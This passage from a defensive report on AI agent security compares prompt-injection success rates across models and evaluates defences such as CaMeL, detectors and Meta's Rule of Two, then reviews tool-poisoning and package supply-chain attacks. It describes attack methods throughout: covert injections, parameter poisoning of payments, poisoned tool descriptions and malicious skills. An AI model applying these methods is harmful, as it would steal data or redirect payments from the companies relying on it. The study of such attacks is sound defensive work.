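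Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent, and no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. VentureBeat reports that professional testers had attacked Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments that Anthropic kept out of the model's training. The Opus 5 result is encouraging but can't rule out occasional failures, because a model that failed in 1% of such scenarios would still pass all 129 about a quarter of the time.

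OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two results for indirect injection. In the first test, GPT-Red, a model OpenAI built to find successful attacks automatically, succeeded in 0.21% of its attempts against Astra, compared with 3.77% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach at a customer.

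OpenAI also used GPT-Red's method to train Astra, so the model had practised against this kind of attacker. OpenAI's second test is more informative because the attacks came from outside the company. Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions against Astra with safeguards on, and estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts per scenario. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%.

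The two cards can't show whether Opus 5, at 2.0%, is safer than Astra, at 8.5%, even though both tests allow 15 attempts and use Gray Swan's attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the tests must have differed in their attacks, in the model's settings or in both. That seven-point difference for a single model is slightly larger than the 6.5-point gap between Opus 5 and Astra.

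One model's improved score doesn't necessarily extend to the developer's other models, either. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, released after Astra, resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's testing. That would mean nearly 3% succeeded, a rate closer to the older GPT-5.6 Sol's than to Astra's. A company that moves its payables agent to a different model should look for that model's own result.

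The choice of attacker can affect the success rate more than the model version does. Single attempts from Gray Swan's fixed collection of attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. VentureBeat reports that Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks to the model, succeeded 7.03% of the time in a coding environment, and 2.09% of the time with Anthropic's safeguards on. Fixed collections also become easier to defend against as developers learn from them, and Gray Swan gives each participating laboratory the attacks that worked on its own models.

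iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on reporting by TechCrunch, gives results from Gray Swan's comparison. Attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model that companies can run themselves, had a rate of 94.3%.

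These models were tested on the same benchmark, so their results are more comparable than those in separate system cards. The difference between 2.3% and 2.5% is too small to matter to a buyer, but both are far below 94.3%. Gray Swan, which publishes the comparison in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, says it keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, and that it has paid over $1 million in prizes to the people who supply attacks.

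Gray Swan relaunched its public competitions in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). In a round from November 16 to 27, participants tried to break 24 models. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, where 0.3% of attempts succeeded, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%. These rates may not describe injection alone, because Gray Swan's contests also collect jailbreaks.

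How vulnerable a model looks also depends on how many attempts the test allows. The success rate of attacks on Nemotron was 11.4% per attempt in the November round and 94.3% within 15 attempts on the benchmark. The two tests used different attacks, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole difference.

### From one attempt to many

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of eventual success. Suppose each attempt has the same probability *p* of working, regardless of the results of the others. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.5%, that chance is about 39% after 100 attempts and first exceeds 50% at 139.

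A 0.5% success rate applies only to hostile documents. The wholesaler receives about 100 invoices a day, nearly all from honest suppliers, so the share of all invoices that hijack the agent would be well below 0.5%. If one hostile invoice arrived each month, 100 attempts would take more than eight years, but a determined attacker could send 100 emails in an afternoon.

Some tests have measured repeated attempts directly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that single attempts succeeded 4.7% of the time in a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks. This is about nine times the competition's rate for the same model, because the competition also counted weak attempts. VentureBeat gives similar results from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, which reports coding and graphical-interface work separately. The table's last column shows the repeated-attempt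 success rate that the single-attempt rate would imply if attempts were independent.

| Model and test | One attempt | At least one success, measured | Calculated, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 attempts | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% in 100 attempts | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards off | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 attempts | almost 100% |
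| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan collection | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 attempts | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan collection | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 attempts | 3% |

The measured figures are all lower than the calculated ones. Rounding in the single-attempt rates could account for some of the difference in the last two rows, but it can't explain the gap between 63% and 99%. Safeguards reduced the figure for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In the coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

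Repetition helps less than the formula predicts because success rates differ greatly between tasks. If attacks succeed 10% of the time on one task in 20 and never on the other 19, the average is 0.5%, as before. But an attacker who picks a task at random and tries 100 times has only about a 5% chance of success, because no attempt will work on 95% of the tasks. The competition showed some of this pattern, since participants never broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios despite thousands of attempts overall.

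The attacks may also be near copies of one another. Gray Swan removed exact duplicates from its data, but a version with one changed word still counted as a new attempt. Sending that version after the original has failed adds little to the attacker's chance of success. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times. In the research Zorz describes, training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

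An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Participants in the competition saw each response immediately and could revise their text, and once they found an attack that worked, their next attempt had a better than 0.5% chance. For several models, successes came faster after someone discovered an effective template, although successes over the whole competition accumulated at a fairly steady rate. Outside a contest, attackers often get no reply, and a failed attempt may alert the company.

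Dependence between attempts also matters when many companies use the same model. If an attacker sends the same hidden instruction to 100 of them, the results are likely to be similar. A 0.5% success rate implies an average of one success per 200 companies attacked, but one campaign might fail everywhere and the next might work at dozens of companies. A long period without incidents is therefore weak evidence of how bad the first one will be.

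### Hostile text on the open web

Contest participants are paid to attack, so their results can't show how much hostile text a working agent will encounter. Google scanned archived public web pages and found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. That could mean there were more attackers, or that the same people copied one template to more pages.

Google counted planted text, which an agent may never read. The advertisement that Unit 42 found is better evidence of an attempted attack, because its hidden instructions were aimed at AI reviewers of advertisements. To prove harm, an investigator would also have to show that a reviewer read the instructions, approved the advertisement because of them and exposed someone to a loss. The company running the reviewer would have that evidence only if it recorded both what the reviewer read and what it did.

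## Which defences against prompt injection hold up?

A company can make prompt injections less likely to succeed by choosing a model trained to resist them, adding warnings or a detector, or designing the system so that outside text can influence very little. Researchers have tested all of these approaches, often on the same benchmark, and the results depend heavily on whether the attacker adapts to the defence.

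### AgentDojo and attackers who adapt

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely shared test. It simulates office email and files, Slack messages, travel booking and banking. Each test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker plants an instruction to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. After the run, ordinary software checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see which tasks the agent completed. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because the planted text might fool it too.

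AgentDojo measures usefulness as well as security. It reports the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly during an attack, and the attack success rate. Without the first two figures, an agent that refused every task would look perfect. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs of a user task and an attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number of pairs above 900.

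Debenedetti and colleagues intended researchers to add new attacks aimed at each new defence, but many developers tested their defences only against fixed collections of old attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) criticise this habit in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They took 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each one repeatedly. After every attempt, the attacker saw how close it had come, revised the text and tried again. Software did the revising in some tests, and more than 500 people did it in an online competition. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

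These attackers had advantages that a hostile supplier might lack, including a large computing budget and, in some tests, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. But anyone can run an open model or a published detector on their own computer and practise attacks on it before sending an email. Nasr and colleagues chose the benchmark and the attack to suit each defence, so their results can't be used to rank the 12 defences.

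### Training the model to resist

A developer can train a model on many documents that contain injected instructions, rewarding it for completing the user's task and ignoring those instructions. A company that buys access to the model gets this protection without changing its own software.

Recent commercial models show the best results. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five current models with no added defence. On three benchmarks that place hostile text in web pages, documents and similar content, including AgentDojo, the models resisted at least 92.78% of the attacks. Average resistance was only 57% to 76% on benchmarks that place the text in a tool's description or in a "skill", a file of reusable instructions that an agent loads. One likely reason is that tool descriptions and skills are supposed to contain instructions, so hostile ones don't stand out.

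Training a model to resist prompt injection can offer little protection against attackers who adapt their methods. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ, another training method, failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. Most of the successful attacks on trained models imitated messages from the system's operator.

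Nasr and colleagues compare this with image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect against new ones. Training gave meaningful protection there only when developers kept generating new attacks as the model learned. OpenAI's use of an automated attacker to train GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, seems closer to that approach.

AI developers say they have made progress against prompt injection but have not solved it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls it a "fundamental, unsolved weakness", and Google's security team made a similar admission in 2026. Newer models still show substantial gains, such as Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol against Gray Swan's attacks. But a test measures only how often particular attackers succeed, so it can't rule out a better attack.

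### Warning prompts and detectors

The simplest defences change only the text around untrusted content. Spotlighting adds markers that help the model distinguish that content from its instructions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the content to keep the model on task.

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching can both look excellent on a fixed test. *APEX* (2026), which presents a newer defence, reran Spotlighting on AgentDojo and found that attacks succeeded 0.16% of the time, with no loss of usefulness. On a second benchmark, where the agent has attacker-controlled tools alongside its normal ones, attacks on the same model with the same defence succeeded 51.13% of the time. Nasr and colleagues report that adaptive attacks on AgentDojo beat both Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching more than 95% of the time.

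A detector is a separate program, usually a small language model, that reads incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an injection. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors against adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against three, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, such as a claim that company policy required an extra step. A detector strict enough to catch those would also block many legitimate messages.

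MELON, another defence in the study, checks the agent's actions rather than the wording of the text. It runs the task a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as summarising the documents. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the documents probably caused it. Attacks not tailored to MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and the success rate rose to 95% when attackers knew how it worked.

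Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Detectors can also reduce how much work an agent completes. In tests for *AgentSys* (2026), an agent protected by a Protect AI detector completed 40.64% of its tasks when nobody attacked, compared with 59.85% for one that used Spotlighting.

A successful attack does more damage if nobody notices it. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) examined 2,087 successful injections and separated covert ones, which left no trace in the agent's final answer, from those the user could see there. They found that the difference depended largely on what the agent did after the hostile action. If it stopped, its answer usually described the action, but if it went back to the user's task, its answer usually covered only the task.

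Lee and colleagues then wrote an attack that steers the agent back to its original task and tested it on 949 AgentDojo pairs with four models and five defences. Each range in the table runs from the least to the most vulnerable model.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded covertly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 32–55% | 18–38% |
| Instruction warning | Tells the model to ignore instructions in tool results | 31–57% | 16–26% |
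| Delimiters | Marks where outside text begins and ends | 36–56% | 15–40% |
| Repeated request | Restates the user's task after the outside text | 17–41% | 12–34% |
| Detector | Blocks text that looks like an injection | 7–12% | 5–8% |
| Task Shield | Checks whether each tool call serves the user's task | 4–20% | 3–18% |

The warning and the delimiters barely reduced the attacks' success rate. The detector and Task Shield reduced it much more, but most of the attacks that got past them were covert. A clerk who reads only the payables agent's summary would miss those, so someone has to check the log of tool calls too.

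All four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind current ones, so the percentages probably overstate the risk with a new model. A language model also decided which answers revealed the attack, although Lee and colleagues report that it agreed well with human reviewers on a sample.

### How CaMeL would process an invoice

Some designs assume that hostile text will fool the model that reads it, so they limit what that model can affect. The best known is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it as an exception to two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

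CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program one line at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) traces the separation of the two models to an earlier proposal of Willison's, to which CaMeL adds a record of where each piece of data came from. In the wholesaler's case, it would work like this:

1. An employee asks the system to process the day's invoices. The first model, the planner, sees this request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that opens each message, gets the order number and amount, looks up the order, compares the two, takes the bank account from the supplier record and prepares a payment.
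2. The interpreter runs the program. When it opens an email, it labels the contents as coming from an outside sender.
3. To get the order number, the interpreter passes the email to the second model, the reader. The reader has no tools. It returns the values the program asked for, and the planner never sees the email's text.
4. The interpreter stores each value with its label, and anything the program calculates from that value carries the label too.
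5. Before preparing the payment, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules. One rule might allow an order number to come from an email but require the bank account to come from the supplier record. If a value breaks a rule, the interpreter can block the payment or ask a person to confirm it, as TechSpot explains.

Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to reveal rival suppliers' prices. Even if this completely fools the reader, the reader can't look anything up or send an email, and the planner's program has no step for either. If the hidden text gives a false bank account, the program still uses the one on record. If a badly written program took the account from the invoice instead, the rule would stop the payment.

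CaMeL's protection depends on its rules. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new tests in which 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded with the rules switched off. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

CaMeL can't protect a field that the plan legitimately fills from the invoice. Some invoices, such as a freight bill that depends on weight, have no fixed price to check against, so the program has to take the amount from the invoice and the rules have to allow it. Hidden text could make the reader return $9,400 for a bill of $4,900, and the interpreter would pass the false figure to the clerk for approval. A supplier could also print the false amount on the invoice, which is ordinary fraud and needs no injection.

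*The LLMbda Calculus* describes a similar gap in CaMeL's original evaluation. One of the two injections that succeeded was a payment that followed a document's directions. CaMeL's designers had excluded this kind of attack from the threats it was meant to stop. The paper treats it as a limit of all defences that track data flow, because three other systems left the same kind of case open. A careless request can also undo the separation. When a user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planner wrote a program that would run whichever tool the file named, and the attack succeeded with the rules off.

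### What CaMeL costs

Several research teams have rerun CaMeL to compare it with their own defences. In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used attacks that change a value in a legitimate tool call, such as the account that receives a payment. The table gives their results beside those from *APEX* and *AgentSys*. Each arrow runs from the undefended agent's result to the same agent's result with CaMeL.

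| Test | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, in *APEX* | 88.66% → 76.29% | 17.01% → 1.11% |
| AgentDojo, in *AgentSys* | 29.97% with CaMeL | 0% with CaMeL |
| Changed values, Qwen3.6-27B, in Wang and colleagues | 90.28% → 43.75% | 93.06% → 0.69% |
| Changed values, GPT-4o, in Wang and colleagues | 81.94% → 39.58% | 57.64% → 2.08% |

The security results agree closely, but the two AgentDojo figures for usefulness differ by more than 46 percentage points. Differences in how the teams set up the tools may explain part of the gap. CaMeL's planner must write its program before it receives any data, so it needs the format of every tool's results in advance, which AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed fuller descriptions to be reasonably useful, and treats writing them as a modest, one-time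 job. Each team in the table was also promoting a rival defence and had little reason to optimise CaMeL's performance.

None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested had a design like CaMeL's, and five of the paper's 14 authors had helped to create CaMeL. *APEX* does test CaMeL against adaptive attacks, using selected cases from the benchmark with attacker-controlled tools. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 10.75% to 26.25%. CaMeL's separation of plan and data therefore protects less well when the attacker also supplies a tool.

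CaMeL also uses a lot of tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. At those ratios, a model bill of $350 a month would rise to nearly $1,000, the wholesaler's whole budget. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than prompts and filters, because it has to write a program, rewrite it after errors and call the reader for each piece of outside text.

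CaMeL uses more tokens when its planner can't predict what it will encounter. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000 over the test set, mainly because the planner had to write long programs covering every situation that might appear on the screen. Zhao and colleagues consider CaMeL incompatible with open-ended agents that choose each tool call as they go. It suits invoice processing much better because the steps hardly vary and the company can write the rules once.

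### Meta's Rule of Two

Other designs also give up flexibility for security. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that recommends several ways to stop agents from taking on arbitrary tasks. Meta offers a simpler rule that a company can apply without building an interpreter. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

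- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision, such as human approval, or another reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's three conditions for data theft but widened the last one to include changing data, so the rule also covers an agent that alters a supplier's bank details without sending anything out.

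The payables agent breaks the rule because it meets all three of Willison's conditions. A clerk already approves payments, so removing the reply tool or requiring approval for each reply would make the agent comply.

An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The wholesaler could use this approach for an agent that researches new suppliers online and then compares them with existing ones.

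Meta says the rule reduces the severity of attacks, but it gives no test results. It also warns that users may confirm requests without reading them, and that the rule doesn't cover less serious harms such as false statements in the agent's answer. The rule is still a good first check, because a company can apply it to a list of tools in minutes and it doesn't depend on recognising hostile text.

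### Checks at the moment of execution

Several defences from 2026 inspect each action just before it happens and otherwise let the agent choose its steps freely. Zhao and colleagues' ClawGuard derives rules from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside, and asks the user to confirm them. Software then checks every tool call against the rules and sends unclear cases to the user. ClawGuard stopped every attack on the three benchmarks where hostile text arrived in web pages or other content. Attacks through skills and tool descriptions still succeeded 6% to 13% of the time.

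*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether outside text caused an agent's proposed action. It pauses the agent after a tool returns its results, removes any instructions from those results and reruns the step without carrying out any actions. If the agent no longer proposes the action, the removed text was probably responsible, and the agent continues from the cleaned version. No attack succeeded in the reported AgentDojo tests, and the agent completed 76.10% of user tasks while under attack. False alarms affected 2% to 5% of harmless tasks, which would be two to five invoices a day at the wholesaler's volume.

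APEX turns the user's request into a fixed list of permitted actions and the sources that may supply each value. It also plants decoy values in outside text. No permitted step would use a decoy, so a decoy in a proposed payment shows that the agent took the value from the wrong place. Attackers had no success on five of six benchmarks and succeeded 0.56% of the time on the sixth. They also had no success in three tests with adapted attacks.

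The teams that built these defences also ran the tests. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked had done equally well in their developers' tests, so a company should wait for outsiders to attack the new defences before relying on them. *APEX* acknowledges that its method doesn't cover harm that the user's own request permits, and that it can't fully handle a request such as "execute the TODOs in this email".

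Wang and colleagues use the term "parameter poisoning" for an attack that changes only the values in a legitimate tool call. For example, the agent makes the payment it was supposed to make, but to the attacker's account. Defences that check for unexpected actions often fail to detect this. On Qwen3.6-27B, the attacks succeeded 93.06% of the time with no defence, 79.17% with MELON and 69.44% with Spotlighting.

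Their own defence, AuthorityFlow, uses the request to decide which sources may set each value. Before a tool call goes ahead, it traces each value to its source and checks that the source supports the value and has the authority to set it. This cut the attack success rate to 9.03%, while the agent still completed 82.64% of tasks when nobody attacked. CaMeL was more secure in the same tests but completed only about half as many tasks.

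Blocking a poisoned call doesn't finish the user's task. Under attack, the agent with AuthorityFlow completed only 27.08% of its tasks, or 58.33% with an added step that tried to correct the bad value. AuthorityFlow also relies on a language model for its checks, and when Wang and colleagues used Llama 3.3, attacks succeeded 24.31% of the time.

The wholesaler can protect the most dangerous field, the bank account number, without a second model. If the payment tool accepts only a supplier's identification number and looks up the bank account in the company's records, the agent never supplies an account number that an attacker could change. The attacker could still try to make the agent choose the wrong supplier or amount, so the clerk should compare both with the original invoice and the order.

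## How do an agent's tools become the way in?

If the payment tool looks up each bank account itself, hidden text in an invoice can't change the account. This protection works only if the tool does what its makers intended, and the wholesaler doesn't write all of its own tools. An outside firm maintains the purchase-order server and, like most software firms, builds it partly from free packages by other programmers. An attacker who controls any of this code can steal data or falsify orders even if the model never follows a hostile instruction.

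### What an agent relies on

When the payables agent connects to the purchase-order server, it relies on the tool's description, the program that runs the tool, the results the program returns and the credential that gives access to the database.

| Part of the connection | At the wholesaler | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The text that explains the order lookup to the model | Add instructions for the model to follow |
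| Program | The server's code and the packages it includes | Copy data or collect passwords whenever the code runs |
| Results | Order numbers, prices and quantities | Return false orders or hostile text |
| Credential | The key to the order database | Open the database directly, without the agent |

The model reads the description and the results, but it never sees the code run and usually doesn't see the credential. Training it to resist hostile instructions therefore doesn't protect the code or the credential. The training only partly protects against harmful results, because a result can contain a false price, which isn't an instruction. If the outside firm runs the server on its own computers, it can change the code or the description at any time without the wholesaler installing anything.

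### Poisoned tool descriptions

An agent picks a tool by reading the descriptions in its context window. Suppose someone adds a sentence to the order lookup tool's description to say that every request must include the supplier's latest email. The payables agent might well comply, because tool descriptions normally include rules for using the tool. Whoever runs the tool's server would then receive the emails. According to *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of attack, the security company Invariant Labs named it tool poisoning.

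The agent reads a tool's description while planning, before any tool has run, so a poisoned description can affect how it uses other, legitimate tools. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways to write a poisoned description, including invisible characters and wording that presents a tool as the preferred or safer choice. An administrator who approves a tool from its entry on a settings page may not see everything the model will read.

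*MCPXKIT* (2025) tested three attacks of this type, ten times each. A run counted as a success if the agent used the malicious tool or produced the result the tool's maker wanted. In one attack, the malicious tool's description changed how the agent used a legitimate tool. In another, the tool's maker described it as the best one available. Both attacks succeeded in more than 70% of runs.

With only ten runs, eight successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%. The experiment therefore shows that agents depend heavily on descriptions, but it gives only a rough idea of the rate. The models are also from 2025, although newer ones still had trouble with hostile descriptions and skills in Zhao and colleagues' tests, described earlier.

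Hostile tool descriptions also need their own tests. When *MCPTox* moved ordinary injection text from a tool's results into its description, it succeeded far less often. A model's score against hostile emails is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a hostile description, and an attacker who writes for descriptions can succeed much more often than one who reuses ordinary injection text.

### postmark-mcp: one added line

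Postmark is a service that companies use to send automated email, such as receipts and password resets. In 2025, a developer published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. The security company Koi found that he had copied the code from Postmark's public repository, and that the first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to a server he controlled.

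Postmark confirmed that the package copied users' emails and said the company had no connection with the developer. Postmark had not published its own MCP server on npm, so any server there under its name was an imitation.

The agent could not have detected the theft, because the tool sent the email and returned a success message that didn't list the extra recipient. If the wholesaler had used this package for supplier replies, a clerk who approved every message would have missed the theft too, because the tool added the blind copy after the approval. CaMeL's interpreter would also have missed it, since it checks the values that go into a tool but not what the tool does with them.

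ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to September 17, 2025. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him. That stopped new downloads, but installed copies kept forwarding email until someone removed them.

Koi estimated that the package sent the developer between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. Koi assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that each of those represented one organization, and that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT puts total downloads at just over 1,643, so the package can't have been downloaded 1,500 times a week for long. One company may also account for many downloads. Koi sells a product that blocks such packages, though it does call its figures guesses. Neither Koi nor Postmark names a company whose emails were sent to the developer.

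This theft didn't require an AI agent, because any program that sent email through the package would have leaked the same messages. But the developer chose a kind of package that companies were installing quickly, often without the checks they apply to other software, and that agents used many times a day with nobody watching.

### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers, where it can open files, run commands and use the internet. Users extend it with skills, which most of them get from ClawHub, a public marketplace. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, scanned 3,016 skills and found signs of danger in hundreds of them, according to its report *From Automation to Infection* (2026). That count includes skills that were merely careless, such as those with a password left in the code.

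The evidence is clearer for one publisher, hightower6eu. VirusTotal analysed 314 of its skills and judged all of them malicious, and the number was still growing in early February. They make up about a tenth of the skills scanned, though the scanned skills may not be typical of the marketplace.

One of these skills offered data from Yahoo Finance. The package contained almost no code, and no antivirus program flagged it. But its setup instructions required the user to download and run a program from another site. On a Mac, that program was a version of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

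VirusTotal used Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, to assess what each skill would do, so its totals depend partly on that model's judgement. The Yahoo Finance case has independent support, because 16 security engines also detected the Mac program. VirusTotal counted skills, so its figures don't show how many people ran the setup or what they lost.

The Yahoo Finance skill used the agent mainly as bait. Criminals have long persuaded people to install malware by calling it a required part of a useful program. The agent matters more in some cases in VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), where a skill changes what the agent does in later sessions. This works because the agent follows new instructions it finds in a file, which an ordinary program wouldn't do.

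ClawHub responded to these findings by adding two scanners, one of them VirusTotal's. Unit 42 kept looking between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts behind them. OpenClaw is a personal agent, unlike Microsoft's payables product, but an employee who installs it on a work computer exposes whatever that computer can access.

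### LiteLLM: a genuine package with hostile code

LiteLLM is a popular Python package that lets a program call models from many providers. A company can also run it as a gateway, a server that connects all its agents to their models, so it often holds the keys to several providers' services.

On March 24, 2026, attackers added malicious code to LiteLLM as part of a campaign that security researchers attribute to a group called TeamPCP. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign back to March 19, when the attackers compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. They then compromised npm packages and another scanner, Checkmarx KICS, before moving to LiteLLM. On March 27, they added malicious code to a package from the communications company Telnyx.

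The attackers got into LiteLLM through Trivy, which LiteLLM's release system ran as a security check. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, told customers in *Security Townhall Updates* that the release system had not fixed the version of Trivy it used, so it ran the compromised one. It also ran the scan in the same environment as every other step, and kept long-lasting publishing passwords there. The scanner could read those passwords, and the attackers apparently used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages.

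LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious packages were available on PyPI for about 40 minutes, from 10:39 UTC until PyPI quarantined them. It still advises anyone who installed or upgraded LiteLLM before 16:00 that day to check their systems. The malicious code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to a server LiteLLM did not own.

A company could be affected without choosing LiteLLM, because other packages include it, among them some agent frameworks and MCP servers, and they may download the newest version automatically. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that one of the two versions ran its hostile code whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. The attack was discovered because the package crashed inside a code editor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*. Without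 that mistake by the attackers, the attack might have lasted much longer.

The attack reached many companies in 40 minutes. ITPro reports that LiteLLM is downloaded more than 95 million times a month, or about 88,000 times every 40 minutes on average, although many of those downloads would be of older versions. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of incidents, puts the number of affected software pipelines at 434,000.

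The confirmed loss is the stolen data. If a company's domain appears in the archive, data connected with that company left some computer, but the attackers may not have gone on to use a stolen key to enter the company's systems. Dollar losses would depend on whether they did.

The attack could work without an AI agent. Cory Michal, the security chief at AppOmni, told ITPro that it was a software supply-chain compromise, not an abuse of how a model behaves. LiteLLM offered the attackers many users and a position next to valuable keys.

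### The second LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after March. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists the changes, including separate environments for security scans and for releases, publishing to PyPI without long-lasting passwords, and signatures that let users check where a release came from. LiteLLM also restricted publishing to one account tied to a particular office laptop, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*.

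On October 21, 2026, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM anyway. It stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and some of the project's ready-to-run Docker images contained the same code for about two and a half hours.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* relays LiteLLM's analysis of how an attacker entered an experimental agent platform. On May 27, someone at LiteLLM put a file containing the platform's master key in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key, and an attacker used it to enter the platform on October 10. Before this analysis, LiteLLM had suspected that the attackers used a recently patched flaw.

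The agents on that platform could propose changes to LiteLLM's code using a token that belonged to the owner of the company's account on GitHub, the site that stores the code. The attacker stole that token and used it to get two engineers' tokens. At the start of the week of October 21, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

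An agent did play a part in this attack, although no model misbehaved. LiteLLM had given an experimental agent the owner's access when it needed only permission to propose changes. A token limited to that permission would have given the attacker far less access.

About 49,000 people or automated systems downloaded the bad version, according to a count cited by the cloud security company Wiz. Help Net Security reports that the attackers began testing stolen Amazon cloud keys about four and a half hours after taking them, and checked whether the keys gave access to AI models. Criminals who find such a key can run models and leave the victim with a large bill.

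### Flaws in an honest tool

A tool's maker can also let attackers in by mistake. LiteLLM (2026) disclosed CVE-2026-42208, an SQL injection flaw in the part of its gateway that checks callers' keys. Nobody had altered the software to introduce the flaw. Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, which is an older problem.
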